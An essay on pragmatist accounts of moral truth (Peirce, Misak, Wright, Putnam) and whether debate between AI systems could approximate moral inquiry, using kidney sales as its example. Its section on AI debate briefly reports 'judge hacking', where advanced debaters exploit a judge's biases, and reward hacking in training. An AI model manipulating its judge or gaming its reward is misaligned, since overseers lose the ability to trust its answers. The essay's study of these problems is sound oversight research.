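# Moral truth as the end of inquiry, and whether AI debate can approximate it

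## Moral truth as the result of inquiry, and debate between AI systems

A theory of moral truth explains what it takes for a moral claim to be true. If two people disagree about whether it is wrong to let people sell a kidney, their dispute is within ethics. If they ask what would make one of them right, they are asking a question in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies the nature of moral claims. Philosophers in the pragmatist tradition, who explain ideas through the part they play in practice, have answered that a moral belief is true if it would hold up however far people investigated it. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have worked on a procedure called AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge picks the winner. Both the pragmatist account and AI debate give weight to answers that withstand objections, which raises the question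 of whether such debates could help anyone find out what is morally true.

### What would make a moral claim true

Some philosophers think nothing could make a moral claim true. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) describe two such positions in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*. Non-cognitivists compare a moral claim to an exclamation, which is neither true nor false. Error theorists think moral claims are meant to state facts, but are all false because there are no moral facts. Anyone who thinks some moral claims are true has to explain what makes them true.

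According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), moral realists agree that moral claims purport to report facts, that a claim is true if it gets the facts right, and that at least some moral claims are true. Some versions add that the facts are independent of human thought. This stronger version matters for a comparison with pragmatism, so "moral realism" here means the view that moral truths hold independently of what anyone would conclude. On that view, kidney sales could be wrong even if everyone who ever considered them, for however long, decided that they were acceptable. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* notes that the moral status of an action usually depends on something mental, such as the intention behind it or the pain it causes. A realist can therefore agree that a seller's fear or regret bears on whether the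 sale was wrong, while denying that the conclusions of people judging the sale make it wrong.

Constructivism holds that moral truths are determined by what follows from a procedure or a practical standpoint. One kind of constructivist asks which rules people would accept if none of them knew whether they would be buying a kidney, selling one or waiting for a transplant. Another asks what a person is already committed to by acting for reasons. Both disagree with realists about what makes something wrong. If people choosing under fair conditions would forbid kidney sales, the first kind of constructivist says the sales are wrong because people would forbid them, while a realist says they are wrong independently of that choice.

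The end-of-inquiry account is the view that a true belief is one that would survive inquiry pursued as far as it could fruitfully go. Inquiry here means the process that starts in real doubt and aims at a belief that further experience and argument would not unsettle. A belief can be true on this account even if nobody ever reaches the end of inquiry or gets every inquirer to agree. It is not enough for a belief to last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) explains that some very durable beliefs, including many cognitive biases, would not stand up to investigation. If a society bans kidney sales for centuries and nobody asks why, the belief behind the ban has lasted, but inquiry has not tested it.

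A realist can accept that careful inquiry tends to find the truth, but will insist that even the best inquiry might miss it. The end-of-inquiry account leaves no room for a moral truth that the best inquiry would miss. It also differs from the constructivist views just described, because it does not specify in advance a procedure whose output counts as true. A new kind of experience or a criticism of how people have been inquiring can overturn a belief at any stage.

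### How AI debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed AI debate as a game for training AI systems. Two systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the answers and statements and gives a verdict on which system won, following an instruction such as to favour whichever system said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum (one system's gain is the other's loss), so each system does best by maximising its own chance of winning.

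Under the original rules, each system picks the answer it will defend, and both may pick the same one, so neither has to argue for something false. Some later experiments assign sides instead. For a contested moral question, the relevant case is when the two systems defend opposite answers, whether they chose those answers or were assigned them.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first system objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when a debater resigns because it believes nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels ready to decide. The judge might have felt ready after the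 opening answers, and again after the passport objection, and each time would have missed a relevant fact.

The systems learn the game by self-play, in which a single model plays both sides and training reinforces the moves that win. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned Go this way. To save human time, Irving and colleagues also suggest training another model to predict the judge's decisions and using it to judge most of the debates. After training, a user can accept the system's opening answer on trust, without running a debate. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving described more cautious uses. The system could play out a thousand debates on a question before settling on an answer, or the user could judge a few debates in person and so learn the reasons as well as the conclusion.

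Debate is meant to let a person judge answers that they could not check alone. People can teach some tasks by demonstration, such as how a robot should grip an object. They can recognise success at some tasks they cannot perform. Someone who has never done a backflip, for example, can still see whether a robot has done one well. The difficult cases are answers that look right but contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be mistaken, so the first system must have a chance to reply. The exchange continues until it reaches a point simple enough for the person to judge. *AI safety via debate*, OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the method, compares the debaters to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

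Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, the judge does not have to hear every relevant argument. Strong debaters will each have steered towards the most damaging point available, so a single exchange is evidence of how the others would have gone. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur who watches two professionals play one game of Go. The amateur cannot evaluate the moves, but the winner is probably the better player.

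Interest in the method has grown as AI systems have become more capable. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls debate one of the primary approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily evaluate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model by self-play both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. The judge was a weaker language model, which stood in for a human supervisor less capable than the system they supervise.

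### The missing answer key

Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics because a program can compare each final answer with a reference answer. In their main debate runs, they kept the reference answers out of training and used them only to measure how often the judge was right. They wanted to imitate the situations where people would most need debate, such as value judgments, which have no reference answers.

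Nobody has a reference answer to the question about kidneys. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) explains that people want to use debate for questions on which they have no other source of truth, since if they had one, they could train AI systems on it directly. But without a source of truth, they can't measure whether a debate produced the correct answer. The paper recommends starting with questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge doesn't, then moving gradually towards value-laden questions.

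In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving offered two partial ways around the problem. An experimenter can pick a question where only one aspect of the right answer is clear. For example, two job applications that differ only in a name suggesting the applicant's race should get the same treatment, so if a debater wins by exploiting the name, the method has a fault. The experimenter can also find two experts who agree on an answer, require one of them to argue against it, and see who wins. Neither test helps much with kidney sales. The name test could show that a judge's view shifts with the ethnicity of an imagined seller, but a judge could pass it and still be wrong about the sale. The expert test needs a consensus, which doesn't exist where informed people disagree, and even where they agree, their agreement might not survive further inquiry.

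LaCroix and Luccioni go further and argue that nobody can build a benchmark for ethics, meaning a set of questions with a standard for scoring a system's answers. They reason that a benchmark requires a ground truth, and that a ground truth in ethics requires moral realism, which is in dispute. The second inference is unjustified, because constructivists and holders of the end-of-inquiry account also think that some moral claims are true. They disagree with realists about what makes those claims true. Still, much of the practical difficulty remains. Even if there is a fact about which belief about kidney sales would survive inquiry, inquiry has not gone far enough to establish it, so an experimenter cannot use it to score answers.

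Opinion surveys do not fill the gap. The Moral Machine, an online game, asked people how a self-driving car should behave in an unavoidable accident. LaCroix and Luccioni object that its data describe what people say they would choose and do not establish what anyone ought to choose. A poll about kidney sales would have the same limit, because it would record the present opinions that inquiry is meant to test.

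Another difficulty is that moral debates do not always end in a fact the judge can check. In another of Irving and colleagues' games, two people argue over whether a photograph hidden from the judge shows a cat or a dog. Each may reveal one pixel, which cannot be a lie, and a good debater can narrow the dispute until one pixel settles it. A debate about kidney sales can sometimes narrow in this way, for instance to how many sellers in a particular study reported worse health. At other times it will narrow to a statement such as "consent given out of desperation does not count", and the judge will have nothing like a pixel to check and must rely on moral judgment. Irving and colleagues acknowledged this problem from the start. They wrote that one can believe debate works for cats and dogs and easily doubt that it works for complex moral questions, because it is unclear whether argument can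 move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with.

### The kidney question

The claim "it is wrong to let people sell a kidney" is about what the law should allow, so no country's existing law settles whether it is true. Someone might think that selling a kidney is nearly always a bad decision but that the state should not forbid it.

Several kinds of evidence and argument bear on a moral claim about kidney sales. People who have sold a kidney can explain why they did it, what they understood beforehand, and how they regard the decision years later. Records of legal and illegal schemes can show what happened to sellers' health and debts, and whether more patients received transplants. There are also arguments about whether poverty makes a seller's consent less than free, and whether a buyer can exploit a seller who is better off for the sale. A judge can check a reported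 figure against its source. Testimony takes more care, because the sellers who come forward may not be typical, and an argument about exploitation may depend on a distinction the judge has never needed to draw. Inquiry into the claim would have to consider all of these, along with any considerations nobody has yet raised.

Proponents of debate sometimes describe its aim in terms close to the end-of-inquiry account. Irving and Askell are looking for the answer a person would give with access to all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think, and help in avoiding biases. In the interview, Irving called debate an attempt to simulate what would happen if one considered every possible argument. But the match is loose. Irving and Askell are concerned with what people want, and they leave open whether any actions are good in a more objective sense. They mostly discuss one individual's values,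 and they expect disagreements between individuals and cultures to persist even after ideal reflection. For the pragmatists, inquiry also draws on new experience as well as longer thought, so a person with unlimited time to think about kidney sales might still learn something from another seller's experience.

The first question is whether a debate between AI systems could be part of moral inquiry. Inquiry starts in real doubt, but the debaters are rewarded for winning, so it is not obvious that their exchange counts as inquiry. The second question is whether the judge's verdict can be trusted. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) finds that human judges gain more from debate than weaker AI judges do. It also warns of "judge hacking", in which advanced systems learn to exploit a judge's prior beliefs and biases. Judge hacking is one form of local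 persuasion, which means winning over a particular judge on a particular occasion by means that would not survive further scrutiny. Irving and colleagues suggest asking judges for their opinion at several points in a debate, to see whether they have stopped changing their minds by the end. But a judge may stop because no good objection remains, or because a debater has found an appeal that this judge cannot resist. If a judge hears the case about kidneys and decides that the sales are wrong, what would distinguish the first kind of verdict from the second?

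## Peirce and Misak: a true moral belief would survive all further inquiry

Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), the American logician who founded pragmatism, described the link between truth and inquiry several times, changing his wording. In "How to Make Our Ideas Clear" (1878) he wrote that truth is "the opinion which is fated to be ultimately agreed to by all ...". Critics of pragmatism usually attack this version, and its references to fate and agreement are both problematic.

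*Knowability, the end of inquiry, and epistemic hope* (Dabay, 2016) explains this fate through Peirce's view that real things affect people's senses in regular ways, so that evidence about them would eventually turn up if people kept investigating. The claim concerns what people would come to believe if they went on inquiring, and it does not predict that they will. In 1905 Peirce used "destined" for opinions that do not depend on accidental circumstances, and he allowed that the perversity of whole generations might delay them.

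Final agreement is harder to defend as a mark of truth. If a plague killed everyone who approves of kidney sales, the survivors' agreement might be final, but it wouldn't show that they were right. People living at the end of inquiry also couldn't know that they had reached it, since the next surprise might come tomorrow. The Canadian philosopher Cheryl Misak therefore drops the idea of a final state. In *C. S. Peirce on Vital Matters* (2002), she prefers a formulation that she finds in Peirce's writings of 1901 and 1908, on which a belief is true if no further experience or argument would overturn it, however far people investigated. Someone may hold such an "indefeasible" belief today, but according to Peirce's fallibilism, no one can ever be certain that a belief is indefeasible.

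Misak treats indefeasibility as something people commit themselves to when they call a claim true, not as a definition of "true". Peirce's pragmatist maxim requires a genuine belief to make some difference to what the believer expects, and she applies the maxim to truth itself. If we say it is true that kidney sales are wrong, we should expect the claim to hold up when sellers describe their lives and when critics produce counterexamples. Even one truth that was not indefeasible would refute a definition, but Misak's account can survive such a case, although it also explains less.

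A realist will object that this describes how we treat truths but not what truth is. Misak replies that it leaves out nothing useful. Inquirers want their beliefs to fit the evidence, cohere with one another, guide action reliably and help them understand other people. She thinks a belief that really met all such aims would be true, and that truth is not a further aim beyond them.

### What counts as moral experience

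Peirce applied the account to ethics in a manuscript of 1911. He wrote that good morals is the kind of behaviour that people would come to approve if they studied right behaviour far enough. He then proposed to open a textbook by defining ethics as the theory of how to do as one would like, if one had considered sufficiently what one would find satisfactory. This does not quite match the first definition, because it depends on what would satisfy a single person on reflection, and a buyer and a seller of kidneys might reflect fully and still find different things satisfactory. Misak builds on the first definition, with its idea of continuing study.

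Inquiry can test moral beliefs only if something can count against them. Peirce's notion of experience allows this because it includes anything that forces itself on a person, whether or not it comes through the senses. Mathematics was one of his examples. A geometer adds a line to a diagram, sees a relation she did not expect, and has to correct her belief, even though she invented the diagram. Peirce wrote in 1901 that ethics rests on facts of everyday life that people can observe without special instruments.

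Ordinary moral thinking fits this description fairly well. People listen to the other side, imagine themselves in someone else's position, and sometimes find that they can no longer believe what they did before. A supporter of kidney sales might hold that an adult's consent is always enough. Then she imagines a man who consents because a moneylender has threatened his children, and she can't accept that his consent is enough. An opponent who assumes that every seller regrets the sale may meet one who doesn't. Misak points out that someone who decided how to treat other people by tossing a coin would not be making a moral decision.

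People can feel compelled to believe something false. Peirce said that people's horror of incest is "simply felt", and he regarded feeling as the only ground for moral judgments, but he also held that every kind of experience can mislead. Disgust at the idea of selling organs might be a response to something wrong with the practice, or it might fade with familiarity. The same goes for a judge who feels unable to resist a debater's example. On Peirce's account, such feelings deserve some weight because they are experiences, but later experience may overturn them.

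Henrik Rydenfelt, who also works in Peirce's tradition, doubts that so broad a notion of experience can serve Misak's purpose. A belief that anthracite is a good fuel yields the prediction that it will burn if lit. Misak accepts that moral beliefs don't yield predictions like that, and says only that they respond to experience. Rydenfelt objects in *Democracy and Moral Inquiry* that her claim is trivial if "experience" covers whatever a belief responds to. If it excludes some things, such as religious revelation, she needs a standard for what counts as evidence, and other people may reject her standard. Peirce's emphasis on compulsion excludes the coin toss but not revelation, which believers often describe as irresistible.

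### Instinct and "vital matters"

Some of Peirce's remarks seem to put ethics outside inquiry. In lectures at Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1898, he said that people should settle "vital matters", the practical and moral questions on which they must act, by instinct and custom. Someone deciding how to live can't leave the question to later generations, as a scientist can. Peirce admitted that this view implied conservatism. In 1905 he compared ethics to a composite photograph of the consciences of a community's members, a traditional standard that people accept with only a pretence of criticism. On that view, a community that finds kidney sales repugnant should simply keep forbidding them.

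Misak reconciles these remarks with the rest of Peirce's work by showing how much instinct he allowed in science. Scientists guess at a hypothesis before they test it. They feel that an inference is right before they can justify it, and they rely on habits of reasoning they have never examined. They also start from a large body of beliefs that no experience has yet given them reason to doubt, and Peirce thought it pointless to pretend to doubt such beliefs. If instinct means this inherited stock of belief, we can rely on it in ethics and still revise it when experience goes against it.

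Peirce also claimed that scientists have nothing at stake and so do not really believe their theories. Misak thinks this was a mistake. She prefers a passage from his 1902 research grant application, which describes the scientist's double position. He belongs to a community that will outlive him, so he can wait five centuries for a decision on a hypothesis, but as a working investigator he must be ready the next morning to act on it or reject it. The same could be said of a legislator who has to vote on kidney sales while the evidence is still coming in.

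Misak adds that Peirce exaggerated because he was offended when William James asked him to "be a good boy" and lecture on something more popular than logic. That may explain the tone of the 1898 lectures, but it can't explain his remark about the composite photograph seven years later. Her argument about instinct in science is stronger. It is also supported by what Peirce wrote in 1902, when he complained that morality loses its vitality by resisting change and said that it needed improvement more than any other field. Still, she has to set aside some of what he wrote, so her position is better read as the best one available to a follower of Peirce than as one he held throughout his life.

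### If moral opponents never agree

In a 1902 passage on debate between moral opponents (*Collected Papers* 2.151), Peirce writes that, whatever may be the case with taste, in morals there is ground for hope that debate will eventually lead one party or both to change their sentiments until they agree completely. If it doesn't, he says, all one could conclude is that people differ in their aims. He calls it "monstrous" for one side to condemn the other's moral judgments, since doing so would mean appealing to some other tribunal.

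In this passage, Peirce seems to contradict himself by treating moral disputes as having right answers and then taking this back. Misak interprets the passage using Peirce's view of bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false. Peirce regarded bivalence as a regulative hope rather than a law of logic. A regulative hope is an assumption that people must make in order to inquire into a question, but that may be false. Someone who investigates whether kidney sales are wrong has to hope that the question has an answer. If no amount of inquiry would produce one, the hope was mistaken, and nothing is true or false on the matter.

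Misak expects bivalence to fail more often in morals than in chemistry, but less often than in matters of taste. This fits Peirce's remark that morals are "half subjective, half objective". On her view, some questions in a dispute about kidney sales could have answers while others do not. Inquiry might establish that a scheme that deceives its sellers is wrong, but never settle whether one with honest brokers and generous payment is wrong.

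The second half of the passage makes truth depend on the parties' reaching complete accord. This seems to have the disturbing implication that if some defenders of slavery would never change their minds, whatever they heard, then slavery is neither wrong nor permissible. Indefeasibility gives a better answer. A person can refuse to yield without having any objection that stands up, and his refusal does not overturn the belief that slavery is wrong. On this view, there is no truth of the matter when inquiry, pursued as far as it could fruitfully go, would leave two opposed beliefs equally able to meet every challenge. A realist will say that one of them could still be correct, so here the two views do conflict. How often moral inquiry would end in such a standoff is a separate question, about convergence.

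### The argument from assertion

Misak also argues that anyone with a genuine moral belief must take other people's experience seriously. Rydenfelt reconstructs the argument from Misak's book *Truth, Politics, Morality* (2000). Someone who asserts or believes a claim takes it to be true, so they distinguish between thinking they are right and being right, and accept that reasons could count for or against the claim. In moral matters, those reasons include what happens to other people and how they see it. An inquirer who ignores some of this experience is unlikely to reach the truth, because the experience they ignore may be what would have overturned their belief. For example, someone who concludes that kidney sales are harmless after hearing only from patients and surgeons has not tested that conclusion against the experience of the people with most reason to dispute it.

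Misak takes as her hard case Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933. Schmitt held that politics rests on a distinction between friend and enemy, and that a democracy needs a homogeneous people and may have to eliminate those who are different. This view excludes some people's experience from the start. Misak answers that if Schmitt merely announces what he and his friends intend to do, he gives nobody else a reason to agree. If he claims to be right, she argues, he implies that his view would stand up to experience and argument, so he can't refuse in advance to hear from the people he wants to exclude.

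Rydenfelt thinks Schmitt would not have to accept this, because Misak's notion of belief is too narrow. He draws his examples from Peirce's own essay "The Fixation of Belief" (1877), which describes several ways of settling opinion. One is tenacity, where a person clings to what he already thinks. Another is authority, where an institution decides what everyone must think and enforces it. Peirce criticised both methods but called their results beliefs. A follower of authority even responds to evidence of a kind, since he will change his mind if the authority does, but he doesn't regard a dissenter's experience as evidence.

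Religious belief makes the difficulty sharper. Misak first suggests that religious people have faith rather than belief. She then concedes that a theist who relies on a revelation or a holy book has a genuine belief if she would give it up in the face of stronger reasons. Rydenfelt replies that, for such a theist, stronger reasons may mean another revelation or a better reading of the book. She would then be responding to reasons but not to the experience of people who disagree with her. Schmitt could likewise claim to respond to reasons while ignoring the experience of his enemies.

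Rydenfelt concludes that Misak faces a dilemma. She can insist that only beliefs open to everyone's experience are genuine, but this makes her conclusion true by stipulation, and Schmitt can answer that he doesn't care about having "beliefs" in her sense. Or she can say only that if you want beliefs that will withstand experience, you should take other people's experience seriously. She does say this, and adds that virtually everyone claims to want such beliefs. But even if everyone wanted them, it wouldn't follow that everyone ought to want them. Misak had made the same complaint about John Rawls's attempt to base political principles on ideas that citizens already share.

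Rydenfelt is right that merely having an opinion does not commit Schmitt to listening to his victims. But his objection does not refute the conditional claim, which is the part that matters for judging a debate. Anyone who offers a verdict as evidence of what would survive all further experience has already accepted the aim of finding beliefs that would survive it, and a verdict reached without the sellers' testimony is weaker evidence. Misak has no argument that would convince someone who rejects that aim. Rydenfelt doubts that anyone has one, because he thinks the choice between ways of settling belief is itself a normative question that cannot be answered without circularity.

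### Lost facts and Fitch's paradox

Some truths seem impossible for any inquiry to establish. Winston Churchill sneezed some definite number of times in 1945, but nobody counted, and presumably no evidence remains. If truth is what inquiry would establish, no statement of the number seems to be true. Peirce replied in 1878 that it was unphilosophical to suppose that any question would stay unanswered if people pursued it far enough. An inquirer can reasonably hope so, but it is hard to believe that any amount of inquiry would recover the number of Churchill's sneezes.

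Misak takes a better reply from Christopher Hookway, another interpreter of Peirce. In 1901 Peirce distinguished reality, which is how things are whatever anyone thinks, from truth, which belongs to statements and beliefs. Reality can be definite even when no statement about it would survive inquiry as true. Someone confident that a fact is lost also has no serious use for an assertion about it, because asserting it would commit her to nothing that could later turn out wrong. Misak calls this only a partial solution. We would have to accept that Churchill sneezed a definite number of times even though no statement of the number is true, which many people will find strange. The kidney question is less vulnerable to this difficulty than a question about one forgotten sale, because new sellers can provide new evidence about the practice.

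Fitch's paradox is a more formal objection. The logician Frederic Fitch published the reasoning in 1963, and Dabay applies it to Peirce. If a truth is what people would believe at the end of proper inquiry, it seems that every truth must be knowable. Let Kp mean "someone at some time knows that p" and ◇ mean "it is possible that". The proof runs as follows.

1. Assume that every truth is knowable: for any p, if p then ◇Kp.
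2. Suppose that some truth is never known, so that p and not-Kp.
3. By step 1, this whole conjunction must be knowable: ◇K(p and not-Kp).
4. But anyone who knew the conjunction would know both parts. Knowing the first part gives Kp. Knowing the second part gives not-Kp, because whatever someone knows is true. The two results contradict each other, so nobody can know the conjunction.
5. The supposition in step 2 is therefore false. For any p, if p then Kp.

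The modest claim that every truth can be known implies that each truth is in fact known by someone at some time. So if it is wrong to let people sell a kidney, somebody at some time knows that it is wrong. But people could lose interest in the question, or die out, before anyone knew the answer, and the account was supposed to allow for that.

Peirce held that facts about what would happen are as real as facts about what does happen. Dabay considers a reply Peirce could have based on this view, that the inquirers who would reach the end of inquiry already know all truths in that conditional sense. Dabay rejects the reply because the difference between what someone would know and what someone actually knows still needs explaining, and the proof removes that difference.

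Dabay's own reply is to change the account, replacing the claim that real inquirers can know every truth with the claim that every truth is justifiable. Peirce believed that questions generally get settled in a finite time, but Dabay thinks the history of geometry and physics suggests the opposite, since Riemann and Einstein overturned ideas that had seemed secure. Even when a belief never changes, new evidence can keep improving its justification. If knowledge requires ideal justification, with all the evidence in, then real inquirers almost never have it. This change to the account blocks the proof at step 4, because a person can be justified in believing something false. An ideal inquirer at the end of inquiry would still know every truth that she could know, but Dabay sees no paradox in that, because she is a standard to aim at, not a real person.

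A serious drawback of Dabay's view is that it implies nobody now knows that slavery is wrong, although their belief that it is wrong may be true and supported by excellent reasons. He accepts a limited scepticism and says that inquirers can hope, without proof, that better justification brings them closer to the truth.

A less drastic repair would restrict the account to claims whose truth does not depend on whether anyone finds out. The kidney claim meets this condition. The conjunction in step 2 does not, because learning its first part makes its second part false. The restriction needs a reason other than avoiding the paradox, and Misak's approach may supply one, since she declines to offer a definition and instead describes what people commit themselves to when they assert something. Nobody could assert "this is so, and no one will ever know it" while claiming to know that it is so.

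### What makes the kidney claim true

Suppose it is wrong to let people sell a kidney. A realist says it is wrong whatever anyone would conclude, while one kind of constructivist says its wrongness depends on what people would choose under fair conditions. What would a pragmatist like Misak say?

She would point first to the considerations raised in the argument, such as what happens to sellers and whether poverty undermines their consent. By calling the claim true, she would mean that these considerations would still support it whatever further inquiry produced. She would not point to a separate moral fact that might hold even if all possible evidence and argument counted against it, and in this respect she is closer to the constructivist. But she would not treat the matter as settled if people choosing under supposedly fair conditions permitted the sales. A seller's later testimony could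 show that the conditions had left out something important, and then the procedure would have to change.

The realist can reasonably ask whether the belief would survive because the sales are wrong, or whether the sales are wrong because the belief would survive. Peirce's 1911 sentence about good morals suggests the second. Misak avoids the choice by treating truth as metaphysically neutral, and she uses Peirce's view of mathematics as a model. Peirce wrote that a mathematical proposition is true if nobody could ever find a case in which it fails, whether or not any real thing corresponds to it. Moral claims could be true in the same way without describing a physical reality.

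The comparison with mathematics shows that truth without physical objects is at least intelligible, but not that moral inquiry would tend to settle as mathematical inquiry does. Peirce could explain why inquiry in physics would tend to settle by pointing to independent objects that keep affecting everyone who investigates them. Proof plays a similar part in mathematics. In ethics, Misak can point to shared human circumstances and the surprises of moral experience, but these are weaker grounds for expecting an answer, so she expects bivalence to fail there more often.

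### What a debate can contribute

If moral truth is what would survive all further inquiry, then no actual debate can make a moral claim true. For Peirce and Misak, a verdict is an event within inquiry, and the winning claim is true only if it would survive objections nobody has raised yet and experiences nobody has had. Many verdicts for the same claim might be better evidence than one, but they would not make it true either. A constructivist, by contrast, could in principle choose debate as the procedure that fixes moral truth, and the judge's verdict would then determine what is wrong.

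A debate between AI systems can still be a stage of inquiry, if arguing for an assigned side counts as inquiry at all. It may raise an objection that the judge had not considered, or show that a familiar argument depends on a false report. The verdict is then fallible evidence of where inquiry would lead. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the considerations that persuaded the judge would still persuade her after she had heard all the others. If the debaters know about kidney sellers only through brokers' reports, even a skilful debate may leave out the sellers' own experience, which is most likely to overturn the verdict.

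Another problem is that the judge in a debate has to name a winner. Peirce thought that inquirers must hope for an answer to every question they take up, but he accepted that some questions would never be answered. If the question of whether kidney sales are wrong has no answer, a debate about it will still produce a winner, and the verdict will look the same as one on a question that has an answer.

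People often have to act before they can find out which kind of question they face. Peirce discussed a man who thinks carefully about his duty but reaches the wrong conclusion because he has missed some aspect of the case. Peirce said the man is right to follow his conscience, even though further deliberation would have led him to the opposite conclusion. Similarly, a legislature might be justified in acting on the verdict of a careful debate about kidney sales. It would still have reason to record what happens to the people who then sell their kidneys, or who are no longer allowed to, and to change the law if their experience counts against it.

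## Wright and Putnam: truth as warrant that no improvement would remove

Peirce and Misak describe truth by how a belief would fare in further inquiry. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam and the British philosopher Crispin Wright put a similar idea in terms of warrant, which means good enough reason to assert a claim given the information at hand. Ordinary warrant can be lost. For example, someone may have warrant to say that kidney sales are wrong after reading a report about sick sellers, then lose it after reading the next report. Putnam and Wright each tried to say what sort of warrant would be secure enough to count as truth.

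### Putnam's ideal conditions

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam called truth "an idealization of rational acceptability". He proposed that a statement is true if people would be justified in accepting it under ideal conditions for investigating it. He compared these conditions to a frictionless surface in physics. Nobody can produce them, or even be certain of having come close. *Putnam's Internal Realism in Retrospect* (2018) explains that the idealisation keeps truth distinct from everyday justification.

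Putnam argued against a kind of realism on which a theory could fully meet every standard people have for judging theories and still be false. If the case against kidney sales fully met every such standard, he would have thought it made no sense to add that the sales might still be acceptable.

Many readers took Putnam to mean a single state of complete information in which people could settle every question. In 1990 he denied ever meaning this, because finding out one thing can prevent people from finding out another. He said that for each statement, some situations are better than others for judging whether it is true. For example, he is well placed to judge whether there is a chair in his study if he looks while he is in the room with the lights on, good eyesight and a clear head.

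Such a list is much harder to complete for the kidney claim. It would include long-term health records, testimony from sellers not chosen by a broker, and a judge with no money at stake. Presumably it would also include good moral judgement. But if "good" judgement means whatever judgement gets the answer right, the account is uninformative. Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, makes the general point that even an extreme realist could accept an account of truth if it described the right conditions as whatever it takes to be right. He asks for a description that builds on people's ordinary idea of a reliable appraisal.

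The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga found a logical fault in such accounts. Let Q be the statement "conditions are ideal". According to these accounts, necessarily, any statement is true if and only if people would believe it if Q held. Wright's version of Plantinga's argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose that Q could hold without people believing Q.
2. In that situation Q is true, because conditions are ideal. But by the account Q is not true, because people in ideal conditions don't believe it.
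3. The supposition is therefore impossible, and people in ideal conditions must believe that their conditions are ideal.
4. So people would believe Q if Q held. By the account, that makes Q true, and conditions are ideal already.

Nobody accepts that conclusion. A related objection is that putting a judge in ideal conditions can change the facts she is supposed to judge. Wright answers both objections by weakening the account to this: if someone appraised a claim under good enough conditions, the claim would then be true if and only if she believed it. This version also avoids Fitch's paradox, but it does not directly cover claims that nobody has appraised under such conditions. The gap is small for kidney sales, since studying them carefully would presumably not change whether they are wrong.

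Putnam gave up the view, apparently in 1990. In his Dewey Lectures, published in 1994, he defended a "common-sense" realism on which there are truths that nobody is able to recognise. His example was Lizzie Borden, whom a Massachusetts jury acquitted of murdering her father and stepmother with an axe. It may be true that she killed them even if nobody can ever establish it, and it would be true simply because she did.

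Wright thinks Putnam could have kept his earlier view and still said this. A witness in the house would have been well placed to know, and the view requires only that such a position exist, not that people today can occupy it. The Borden case, like that of Churchill's sneezes, shows that people can lose access to facts, but not that kidney sales could be wrong in a way that someone who had all the facts and had thought about them well would miss.

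### Superassertibility

Wright's own proposal, in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), does not appeal to ideal conditions. He calls a statement superassertible if people have warrant to assert it in some state of information and would keep that warrant however they enlarged or improved that state. People can improve a state of information by checking what is already in it. For example, a researcher who discovers that an interpreter mistranslated the sellers' answers has improved her information without interviewing anyone new.

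In symbols, let S be the set of states of information that people could attain. Let s ≤ t mean that t is either s itself or an improvement of s, and let W(p, s) mean that the information in s gives warrant for p. Then:

p is superassertible if and only if ∃s ∈ S such that ∀t ∈ S, if s ≤ t then W(p, t).

In words, p is superassertible if there is an attainable state s such that p has warrant in s and in every attainable improvement of s. The order of the two quantifiers matters. Suppose that inquirers always regained the warrant for p after losing it, but always lost it again. Every state would then have some improvement in which p had warrant, but p would not be superassertible, because there would be no state from which the warrant lasted. The definition doesn't require anyone to reach s, or to know that they have reached it.

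Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, contrasts superassertibility with Peirce's view, which he reads as placing truth at an ideal limit where all the relevant information is available. Superassertibility needs no limit, since it concerns an investigation that could go on indefinitely. The contrast holds for some of Peirce's wordings, but Misak's indefeasibility is very close to superassertibility.

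### Why it might be truth for morals

Wright seeks a position between moral realism and the two views that deny moral truth. One of these, error theory, holds that moral claims are all false. But people distinguish acceptable moral claims from unacceptable ones by fairly demanding standards, so Wright asks why moral truth shouldn't consist in meeting those standards.

Wright uses a simple argument against the view that moral claims only express attitudes: stealing is wrong; if stealing is wrong, so is conniving at it; therefore conniving at stealing is wrong. Anyone who accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion is irrational. The philosopher Simon Blackburn once offered an analysis on which such a person merely lacks an attitude she would approve of having. That would be a failure to live up to her values, but Wright thinks her failure is one of logic.

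Wright's positive case starts from the idea that "true" is whatever obeys certain basic principles. One is that to assert something is to present it as true. Another is that the statement "kidney sales are wrong" is true if and only if kidney sales are wrong. Others are that truth differs from justification and that a statement that is ever true is always true. These principles do not settle what truth consists in, and Wright thinks it may vary with the subject, as identity does. A table is the same table as yesterday's because it has followed a continuous path through space and time, while two lines have the same direction because they are parallel. "Same" has one meaning in both cases, even though different things make it apply. Similarly, truth in physics could consist in fitting independent objects, and truth in ethics could consist in lasting warrant.

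Lasting warrant, which Wright calls superassertibility, can serve as truth only where it makes no sense to suppose that a truth is beyond human recognition. Comedy is his clearest example. It is hard to understand how a situation could be funny if human beings were unable, even in principle, to see that it was. He thinks many people would find it almost as hard to understand how something could be wrong if a receptive and careful moral thinker could never detect that it was. Those people can take moral truth to be superassertibility.

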